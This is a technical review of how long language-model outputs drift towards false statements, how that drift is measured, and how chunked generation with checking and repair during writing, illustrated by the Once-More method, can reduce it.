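# Checking Language-Model Output While It Is Being Written: Chunked and Self-Checking Generation as a Defence Against Drift

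## How long outputs drift, and how drift is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write by predicting which words come next. When they write encyclopaedia-style articles, reports, stories or long calculations, they often begin with correct statements and add false ones later. Chunked or self-checking generation is a family of methods for reducing this problem. The system writes a piece of text, called a chunk, checks it, and repairs or discards it if the check fails, before writing the next. How well this can work depends on why the errors arise and where in the text they occur.

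A model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's request and everything it has written so far, and a selection rule picks one to add to the text. This procedure never changes earlier tokens. The model can write a correction later, but the mistaken words stay in the text on which it bases every later prediction.

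Drift is a fall in truth, relevance or coherence as an output continues. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a false or unsupported factual statement that the model presents as true. Fabrications can occur anywhere, including the opening sentence, but when an output drifts, they become more common towards the end. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model's biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly called her a former flight attendant, but then fell into a loop and called her a former actress, a former model, a former Miss Thailand, a former Miss Universe and a former Miss World. Other biographies drifted less visibly, with plausible details that were true of a relative or made up.

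### Counting true and false statements

Anyone who wants to measure drift has to count true and false statements, and sentences are poor units for this. In biographies by ChatGPT, a sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split texts into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed a division of each biography into atomic facts and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The factual precision of one text is

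factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

and a system's FActScore is the average of this share over the prompts it answers. Prompts on which it abstains drop out. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, 71.5%.

Spataru and colleagues illustrate the grading with two sentences about the rapper Iggy Azalea. The sentences place her in Melbourne and credit her with the hit single "Fancy" and a debut album called *Ignorant Art*. The automatic version of the procedure extracted eight atomic facts and marked five as supported, a factual precision of 62.5%. The other three failed because *Ignorant Art* is a mixtape, not an album. The procedure counted this one mistake three times, once each for the claims that she had such a debut album, that the record was a debut album and that it was an album at all. Some of the clustering of errors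 in such data therefore comes from splitting the text into atomic facts.

The measure also favours brevity, since a model that states three safe facts can outscore one that states forty with a few errors. It depends on the reference too. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of one of his films. FActScore marked the statement as unsupported because the director appears on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. When annotators could consult the whole internet, FActScore agreed with them on only 70% of facts. The paper's own method, which checks Wikipedia first and then Google for whatever Wikipedia leaves unsupported, agreed with them on 89%. The later part of a biography may well turn to films, colleagues and places that the subject's own page omits,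 so a narrow reference can make the decline in accuracy look steeper than it is.

Min and colleagues also sorted the facts by their position in the text. For all three systems, precision was significantly lower in the later part. They suggested that this happens because biographies open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors may lead to later ones.

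### A score for drift

A falling average leaves open how sharply individual texts turn from true to false. Spataru and colleagues built a score for this. Take a text with N atomic facts in order and split it after fact k. Then compute

score(k) = ½ × [ supported facts among the first k ÷ k + unsupported facts among the rest ÷ (N − k) ]

A text's drift score is the highest score(k) over all permitted splits, and the k that gives it is the drift point. The parameter m sets the minimum number of facts on each side of a split. In the paper's example, the best split falls after fact 8. The share of supported facts before the split is 0.88 and the share of unsupported facts after it is 0.78, so the drift score is their average, 0.83. A text with all its true facts before all its false ones would score 1.

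The authors had Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies and graded them with an adapted FActScore procedure. The average drift score was 0.78, the same as GPT-4's. Model size made little difference to the score. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.76, although its factual precision was ten percentage points lower than the 70-billion version's. In 37% of the paragraphs the drift point lay within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% of paragraphs had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. The authors found no correlation between paragraph length, drift score and the relative position of the drift point.

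These scores overstate the drift, because each is the highest from about forty possible splits, and the highest of many noisy values lies above their average. If true and false facts came in random order, the expected score at any split fixed in advance would be 0.5, but the expected drift score would be higher. Splits near either end are the noisiest, because one side holds only a few facts. For example, suppose the first fact in a biography is true and 44% of the rest are true, in random order. If m allows a split after the first fact, the score at that split is ½ × (1.00 + 0.56) = 0.78, the same as Llama 2 70B's average. This noise also makes drift points more likely near the ends of a text, where the paper found most of them, although the peak in the first tenth remained when the paper required more facts on each side.

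The permutation test is therefore stronger evidence than the average. For each paragraph with a drift score of at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, the researchers shuffled the true and false labels 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled order scored as high as the real one. The main text reports an average probability below 0.02, but the appendix reports fewer than 0.02% of shuffles, which is a hundred times smaller. Even the larger figure is hard to attribute to chance when it is an average over so many paragraphs. The test supports a real ordering in these paragraphs but does not settle whether the others have one.

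### Newer models

All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier. Models have since become far more accurate and write at greater length, though *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) still found that most of about 30 models could not produce more than 4,000 words even when asked.

The decline persists in later models, though it is much smaller on subjects where the model is more accurate to begin with. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of other things, such as viruses or musical concepts, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. In the biographies, precision was 97.1% for first sentences, 92.0% for second sentences, and 90.8% for all sentences after the first. Most of the drop therefore came immediately after the first sentence, which usually contains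 widely known facts.

Smaller models lose more accuracy over the course of an output. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters by putting five related questions into one request. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first requested fact to 30.1% on the fifth. It also fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. These streaks may reflect how obscure each topic was rather than an effect of one answer on the next, since half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed.

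For the models of 2026, the most exact measurements of accuracy at each position in the output come from tasks in which every item has one right answer. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested five image-reading models on listing the coordinates of points in scientific scatter plots. From the first quarter of the output to the last, the share of listed points that matched a real marker fell from 61.4% to 49.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 50.3% to 27.9% for Qwen3.8 Flash. Incomplete human annotation explains part of the drop, but the models still lost 5 to 10 percentage points on artificial charts with every point on record.

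The models wrote from left to right, so lower precision late in the output might only mean that the right-hand side of a chart is harder to read. Few studies separate lateness from difficulty as cleanly as this one, which mirrored the artificial charts to move the same content from the end of the output to the beginning. On charts with a single data series, that content was 5.8 to 23.9 points less precise when it came late.

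Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, also found that models were more accurate early in an answer than late. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as matrix multiplication and predicting the output of code.

Evidence on prose quality is weaker. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, forced ten open models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction by switching off the token that ends a text. At ordinary settings, another model's grades for the passages fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5. The test measured quality, not factual precision, and it pushed the models past the point where they would have stopped. In long generated stories, *Lost in Stories* (2026) finds that the facts that are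 later contradicted mostly appear 15% to 30% of the way through, and that the contradictions extend towards later sections. Part of that pattern follows from the definition, since a contradiction can only come after the fact it contradicts.

### The compounding argument

One well-known argument predicts the failure of long outputs by arithmetic alone. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of all others, and any wrong token ruins the output, then an output of n tokens is correct with probability

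(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an output of 100 tokens is fully correct about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) trace this form of the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to claim that models that generate text one token at a time cannot succeed at long outputs.

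The same formula also gives reason for optimism, because a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p, and obtain ln(s) ÷ ln(p). At a 50% success rate, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693.

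Neither reading describes drift, because the formula assumes that the thousandth token is as reliable as the first. Only the chance that the whole text is flawless falls with length. Under that assumption, a plot of factual precision against position would be flat. The measured declines in precision mean that the error rate rises as the text grows.

Arbuzov and colleagues attack both assumptions. Errors are not always fatal, because a slip in wording can leave the meaning intact and a model can correct itself further on. Nor are tokens alike. The authors cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they treat these "key tokens" separately:

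P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate for the rest. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have almost no errors, the chance of a correct output is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate.

This weakens the pessimistic argument without refuting it. If key tokens keep making up 9% of a text however long it gets, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The paper's milder curves require k, the number of key tokens, to grow more slowly than the text, which is a hypothesis. The paper describes its model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured the model's three quantities together on one benchmark.

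Dependence between errors can also lower accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks with a fixed answer falls sharply, typically at lengths of 10 to 300, far below the amount of text the models can take in. Errors on these tasks accumulate faster than the formula for independent errors predicts, and the paper's statistical model accounts for this by making the correctness of each position depend on that of every other. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism, in which small inaccuracies in attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their model has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it fit the measured accuracy of Gemini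 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with deviations on some.

### Three explanations of drift

Zhao and colleagues set out three possible reasons why the error rate might rise over the course of a text, and each calls for a different remedy.

Under error propagation, a false statement makes later false statements more likely because the model continues from it. An early error that leads to others this way is said to snowball. If error propagation is the main cause of drift, correcting an error before the model continues makes later errors less likely, which gives checking during generation an advantage over checking a finished draft.

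Under the long-context explanation, the growing output itself makes it harder for the model to keep to the request or the source. Correcting factual errors would do little about that, but shorter outputs should help, and so should starting afresh with the task restated.

If facts exhaustion is the cause, the model first writes the facts it has learned best, then fills the rest of the requested length with guesses. Clean text and a short context cannot supply the missing facts. The remedies would be to provide outside evidence or stop earlier. Spataru and colleagues tried both, and also tried reranking alternative sentences.

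The best-known evidence for propagation comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of yes-or-no questions, 1,500 in total, asking whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a given state and college ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before any working, and always followed a wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9,677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When each model was asked about its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Missing knowledge cannot explain the errors the models recognized, since they judged those claims correctly once the earlier answer was no longer in the context.

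Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then answered all the senator questions correctly and erred on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. GPT-4 still made snowballed claims in about 95% of the cases it got wrong. However, the questions were a severe test because each forced the model to commit to an answer it could defend only with a false claim, which seldom happens in ordinary expository prose.

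Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-4o's biographies and found very little. A false fact slightly raised the chance that the next fact was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation vanished for later facts. They also falsified opening sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. Precision dropped by 14 points in the opening sentence and by half a point in the second. Over everything after the opening, it was marginally higher than with the original opening (91.2% against 90.8%).

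They also found no effect from long context. They had the model write about a person's early life at varying length and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section's precision stayed at about 92.5% whether roughly 100 or 400 words came before it. Their results did support exhaustion as a cause. With total length held equal, biographies that spent 400 words on one topic were 2.3 to 2.9 points less precise than those that spent 200 words on each of two topics. They conclude that exhaustion is the main cause.

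This is the most direct test available for encyclopaedic text written from memory, but it covers one model and outputs of around 500 words. The errors in the falsified openings were also minor. A birth date that is off by a year places almost no constraint on the rest of the text.

Results change when the model has to build on its earlier output. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no recall from memory and no planning, yet accuracy on single turns fell as it went on. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect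 at that turn when the history had no errors, so length alone hardly lowered their accuracy, but errors in the history still did.

By contrast, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which are trained to reason before each answer, maintained stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Hiding the history also helped models without such training, but prompting those models to verify their own answers did not fully fix the problem. For current reasoning models, error propagation may be a smaller danger than the 2023 experiments suggest, at least where each step can start afresh from reliable inputs.

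Amit and colleagues used a similar method to separate error propagation from the effect of length. Their models had to translate a DNA sequence letter by letter, swapping A with T and C with G. The researchers corrupted or corrected earlier letters of the answer and had the model write a later letter again. Earlier errors made the later letter less likely to be correct, and corrupting letters lowered that chance more than correcting them raised it. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had set in after about 67 letters.

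These results differ from those of the biography study largely because the tasks differ. In a running total or a DNA sequence, the prompt contains everything the model needs, so the effects of earlier errors and of length can be seen without missing knowledge obscuring them. A model writing a biography from memory runs out of facts within a few sentences, and one error rarely forces another because the statements depend little on each other. Repairing errors during writing should therefore protect later text most in calculations, code and arguments, where each step uses the one before. In a biography, a repair should mainly fix the statement being checked, and the checker will need evidence that the writing model lacks.

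Dividing the work into chunks does not remove drift by itself. Goel and colleagues cut their charts into tiles and had the models transcribe each tile separately. The share of real points that the models found rose from 48% to 67%, but precision again declined over the course of each tile's output.

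## The loop of writing, checking and repairing, and the size of a chunk

Methods for checking during generation differ in their parts but share a loop:

1. The model writes a chunk, continuing from the request and the text accepted so far.
2. A trigger decides whether to check the chunk. The simplest trigger sends every chunk to the checker, while others send only those that the model seemed unsure about.
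3. The checker accepts or rejects the chunk. It may be the writing model itself, another model, a search engine or a program, and it may explain its verdict.
4. After a rejection, the system edits the chunk, draws a new version or rolls back to an earlier point, and checks the result. After a set number of failures it keeps the chunk anyway, leaves it out or stops.
5. When a chunk passes, the system adds it to the text and saves a restore point.
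6. The model goes on to the next chunk until the text is complete.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, describe a wide range of methods as a self-evaluation followed by a self-update. Checking during generation repeats these two steps many times within one output. *Token-Guard* (2026), for example, scores each segment's risk from the model's internal states and rewrites only the segments that fail. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, by Gupta and Kumar, monitors those states for abrupt reversals. When it detects one, it returns the model to a saved state and steers its computation in another direction.

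The number of repair attempts needs a limit, even with a strong model. *ConWriter* (2026), a system for long stories, reports rule violations back to the writing model. When there were many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. The loop worked in a setting labelled 3K but did not reliably converge at 6K or 12K.

### What a checker can achieve

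Let p be the chance that a newly written chunk contains a fabrication, s the share of bad chunks that the checker catches, and f the share of good chunks that it wrongly rejects. A bad chunk gets past the checker with probability 1 − s and a good one with probability 1 − f. The share of drafts that the checker accepts is therefore

a = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

and the fabrication rate among accepted chunks is

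r = p(1 − s) ÷ a

If the system redraws a rejected chunk until one passes, and the drafts are independent, it needs 1 ÷ a drafts per chunk on average. With p = 0.3, different checkers give these results:

| Bad chunks caught (s) | Good chunks rejected (f) | Fabrication rate after checking (r) | Drafts per chunk (1 ÷ a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 17.6% | 1.96 |
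| 0.3 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30.0% | 1.43 |

In a text of 20 chunks, a checker that catches 70% of bad chunks (s = 0.7) and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones (f = 0.1) reduces the average number of bad chunks from 6 to 2.5. This takes about 28 chunk drafts. If the checker catches only 30% of bad chunks, an average of 5 remain.

Wrong rejections require extra drafts and also raise the fabrication rate, because they remove good chunks from the accepted text. The checker multiplies the odds of a fabrication by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f), where s is the share of fabricated chunks it rejects and f is the share of good chunks it rejects. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, this factor is one third, so odds of 3:7 fall to 1:7, a fabrication rate of 12.5%. Raising f to 0.4 raises the rate to 17.6%. A checker that rejects good and bad chunks equally often does not change the rate.

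Further redrawing cannot push the rate below r. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about computer programs that a system redraws until they pass a set of tests. However large the budget, some of the programs that pass are wrong, and their share sets an upper bound on accuracy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a limited number of drafts. In the notation used here, the chance of having accepted a good chunk within N drafts is

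(1 − r) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

For the checker with s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, this is 63% after one draft, 81% after two and 87% after four, and it never exceeds 87.5%.

Real checkers can be weaker than this. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so s = 0.49 and f = 0.07. If these rates held for chunks of text, checking would lower a fabrication rate of 30% only to 19%.

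The catch rate s also depends on which model wrote the text. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The stronger model's errors were harder to catch, so s has to be measured again whenever the writing model changes.

A selective trigger lowers s further, because some bad chunks never reach the checker. If the trigger sends 60% of the bad chunks and 20% of the good ones to a checker with s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the whole system has s = 0.42 and f = 0.02, and the fabrication rate falls from 30% to 20%.

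### When new drafts repeat the old mistake

The formulas treat each draft as a fresh try with the same chance of a fabrication. Iyengar shows that this assumption can fail badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that chance, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

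The same thing happens in factual text when the model lacks a fact it needs. Suppose this is true of 20% of chunks, where the model fabricates in every draft, while in the other 80% it fabricates in 12.5% of drafts. The average is still 30%. With s = 0.7, f = 0.1 and redrawing until a draft passes, the final fabrication rate is 23.6%, compared with 12.5% when every chunk has the same 30% rate. The average number of drafts rises from 1.39 to 1.64. In the chunks where the model lacks the fact, the checker rejects fabrications until it misses one.

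A chunk that passes only after several drafts is therefore more likely to contain a fabrication. In this example, 12.5% of the chunks accepted on the first draft contain one, compared with 30% of those accepted on the second and 86% of those accepted on the fourth. Leaving a chunk out after two rejections would lower the overall rate to 15.6% but would omit 12% of the chunks. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where problems that took more attempts were also more prone to wrong solutions that passed the tests. When they assigned a penalty to such solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation, and could be zero if the penalty exceeded the value of a right solution.

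Some errors recur in every draft. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent ones. A system cannot detect self-consistent errors by comparing drafts or repair them by drawing new ones.

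A different model can often catch a model's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This supports using a checker from another model family, since a model that checks its own text is likely to have a low s where its p is high.

Judges share errors too, which limits how much adding more of them helps. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, slightly more than a single call did. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

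### Once-More, a complete example

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) implements a version of the loop with a trigger, a verifier, written feedback, suppression of rejected tokens and rollback. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the writing model's token probabilities. A chunk is usually a sentence in prose, an equation or step in mathematics, and a function or block in code.

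The trigger uses perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. For each token, the system takes the K most likely candidates, with probabilities q₁ to q_K, and computes

perplexity = exp( −(log q₁ + … + log q_K) ÷ K )

It averages this over the chunk and compares the result with a threshold. The researchers used sample outputs to set the threshold so that about a quarter of chunks go to the verifier. The algorithm in the appendix never checks the first chunk of an answer.

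The paper describes this measure as close to 1 when one candidate dominates and higher when the probability is spread out. That is true for K = 1, but for the default, K = 5, the printed formula gives the opposite result. Five candidates at 20% each give a value of 5, while one at 96% and four at 1% each give about 40. Either the code differs from the formula, or the trigger selects the chunks the model was most certain of. In single-run tests, K = 1 scored about as well as K = 5.

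By default, the verifier is the same model as the writer, instructed to act as a strict examiner. It reads the task, the accepted text and the new chunk, and checks such things as algebra, arithmetic and whether the step follows from earlier ones. It either accepts the chunk or rejects it with a suggestion of at most 20 words, which the system adds to the writer's context for the next draft.

Because models often write the same sentence again despite such feedback, Once-More also changes the token probabilities. It gives each token in the rejected draft a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for tokens the model was less certain about. While the model rewrites the chunk, Once-More matches the new draft against the rejected one, lowers the probability of the old tokens according to their weights, and shares the removed probability among the alternatives. Suppose the model still gives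 the old token a probability of 60% and two alternatives 30% and 10%. If Once-More halves the old token's probability to 30%, the alternatives rise to 52.5% and 17.5%.

The suppression weakens as a token moves away from its old position, and the distance over which it weakens needs careful tuning. When the researchers suppressed tokens only at their exact old positions, the model sometimes wrote a few extra words and then repeated the rejected sentence, because its tokens had shifted to positions where they were no longer suppressed. The verifier rejected the sentence again, and the loop ran until it hit the token limit. Accuracy fell below that of unchecked output.

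If a rewritten chunk also fails, the system rolls back to an earlier restore point, because the error may have started earlier. After four rejections in a row, it adds the next draft even if the verifier rejects it, so a finished answer can contain rejected text.

One printed example is about a grid of digits with two rows and three columns. The numbers along the rows add up to 999 and the numbers down the columns add up to 99. The model first treated the columns as sums of single digits. The verifier rejected this and suggested multi-digit numbers, but the equation it proposed was wrong. After a second rejection, the model worked out that three single digits cannot add up to more than 27 and correctly switched to two-digit numbers.

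### What the Once-More tests measured

The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Once-More raised the 14B model's accuracy from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and from 48.0% to 55.6% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its complete draft, reached 28.8% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on GPQA Diamond.

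Gao and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. Feedback without suppression scored 33.3% on AIME and 51.5% on GPQA, while suppression without feedback scored 30.3% and 48.4%. On GPQA, suppression alone added almost nothing, but adding it to feedback raised the score by 4.1 points. This fits the idea that a model needs both feedback on what was wrong and a push away from its first wording.

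The AIME results cannot support fine distinctions because the test has only 30 problems. The whole gain is three problems, and the full system is one problem ahead of feedback alone. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on such small tests can have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs that differ only in their random seed. Gao and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. The GPQA gain is more reliable, at about 15 of 198 questions. Single runs of the default setting elsewhere in their paper still ranged from 52.0% to 55.5%, though all of them beat the unchecked model.

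The models also ran in Qwen3's non-thinking mode, which leaves the block reserved for reasoning empty (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the 14B model in thinking mode highly competitive with QwQ-32B, which scores 79.5% on AIME 2024. Turning on thinking mode would therefore probably have improved results far more than Once-More did, and the Once-More paper does not test whether the loop helps in that mode.

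The evidence about fabrication is indirect. The benchmarks grade a final answer, such as a number or a letter, and nobody counted the false statements in the text leading to it. A model can reach the right answer through a false claim, or the wrong answer through one mistake after ten true claims. The paper also does not report s and f for its verifier, so its results cannot be put into the formulas above.

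The test of strong and weak verifiers shows how much depends on the checker. It paired writers and verifiers of different sizes (accuracy in %):

| Writer | Verifier | AIME 2024 | LiveBench reasoning | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | none | 26.6 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 14B | 4B | 30.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 |
| 14B | 8B | 36.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| 14B | 14B | 36.6 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
| 4B | none | 13.3 | 20.3 | 43.9 |
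| 4B | 4B | 16.7 | 33.0 | 47.5 |
| 4B | 8B | 23.3 | 38.5 | 52.5 |
| 4B | 14B | 33.3 | 41.0 | 54.0 |

With the 14B verifier, the 4B writer scored 54.0% on GPQA, higher than the 14B model on its own. Better error detection may explain part of this, but the verifier also receives the question and writes suggestions, so it can contribute its own knowledge to the answer. A 14B verifier that only accepted or rejected the 4B model's chunks would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not test one. In the component test, suppression without any feedback gained only 0.4 points on GPQA, a hint that the gain depends mostly on the feedback.

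### How large a chunk should be

Gao and colleagues also varied the length of a chunk, again with the 14B model (accuracy in %):

| Sentences per chunk | AIME 2024 | LiveBench reasoning | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 52.3 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| 32 | 30.0 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 64 | 26.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 50.0 |
| Unchecked | 26.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 |

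Chunk length made no clear difference to accuracy between one and four sentences. Accuracy was lower at 32 sentences, and at 128 it was close to that of unchecked output. The test did not cover lengths between 4 and 32 sentences, where many paragraphs fall.

Part of the decline may come from the design of Once-More. The algorithm does not check the first chunk, so with chunks of 128 sentences, an answer that fits into one chunk would not be checked at all. Averaging perplexity over a long chunk also hides a single doubtful sentence among many ordinary ones. The last rows of the table are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker would judge a long passage if it received one.

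However, there are general reasons to avoid large chunks. Suppose each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing a fabrication, and the checker is perfect. With one sentence per chunk, the system has to write about 34 sentences to get 32 good ones. If all 32 form one chunk, a draft is free of fabrications only 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19), so the system needs about five drafts, or about 165 sentences. Repairing only the faulty sentence would take less writing, but the model may already have written 30 more sentences that build on it.

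The best interval between checks also depends on the model doing the writing. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models propose several continuations of a mathematical solution and chose among them with a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. They varied the number of steps between scorings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong mathematics model, scoring every third step gave a peak accuracy on MATH-500 about 4 points higher than scoring every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker general model, did best when every step was scored. These results are consistent with stronger models writing longer stretches without an error. The researchers also suggest that a single step, which in their tests ended at a blank line, may be only a fragment of a piece of reasoning, so that scoring it adds noise.

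Very small chunks cause trouble in factual text too. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which falsely claims that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Out of context, the claim looks true because it matches evidence about someone else of the same name, so the checker has to know which Ann Jansson the text is about. But adding every known detail to a claim can make a true one look unsupported, since a source that confirms it may not mention her birth date or her club. The paper recommends adding just enough to identify the person, such as "the Swedish footballer".

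A checker that judges a sentence as soon as it is written also can't use what comes after it. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) had models judge sentences with and without samples of what might come next. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a random false sentence as more suspect than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. When Llama 3.1 8B judged sentences directly, adding four sampled next sentences raised its average AUROC from 68.9% to 71.1%, and most other combinations of model and method also improved. False sentences tended to be followed by more false ones, which gave the checker more evidence.

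A system can get some of this benefit without large chunks. The implementation notes for Once-More recommend chunks of about a sentence, with the verifier reading a sliding window of text that crosses the boundary between chunks.

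## Signals that show which chunks need checking

A single sentence can contain tens of claims, and Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that checking each claim against outside evidence takes several searches and calls to a language model. Most systems therefore check only some chunks. They let through more fabrications than they would if they checked every chunk, but they also wrongly reject fewer good chunks.

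The signals that can trigger a check differ in how much extra work they require. The model already produces token probabilities as it writes. Comparing several samples means generating the answer many times. Detectors that read the model's internal state add little computation during writing, but somebody first has to collect labelled examples and train the detectors.

### Token probabilities

A model's probabilities for the next token give two simple measures of doubt. One is the probability of the chosen token. The other is the entropy of the whole distribution,

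H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

A chunk has many tokens, so the system has to combine their probabilities into one score. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. For a four-token name with probabilities of 0.30, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, these give 0.82, 0.73 and 0.30. The minimum worked best. If a model is unsure who the US president is, it will give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", it will give "Biden" a probability close to 1, and averaging the two makes the low probability harder to detect.

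In an early system that checked text during generation, GPT-3.5 wrote articles on 150 topics, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model listed the key concepts, such as names, dates and places, and the system selected those containing any token to which the model had given a low probability. The model checked these concepts in order, least certain first, by writing a yes-or-no question about each and answering it from web search results. As soon as one concept failed, the model used the search results to repair the sentence and moved on to the next sentence.

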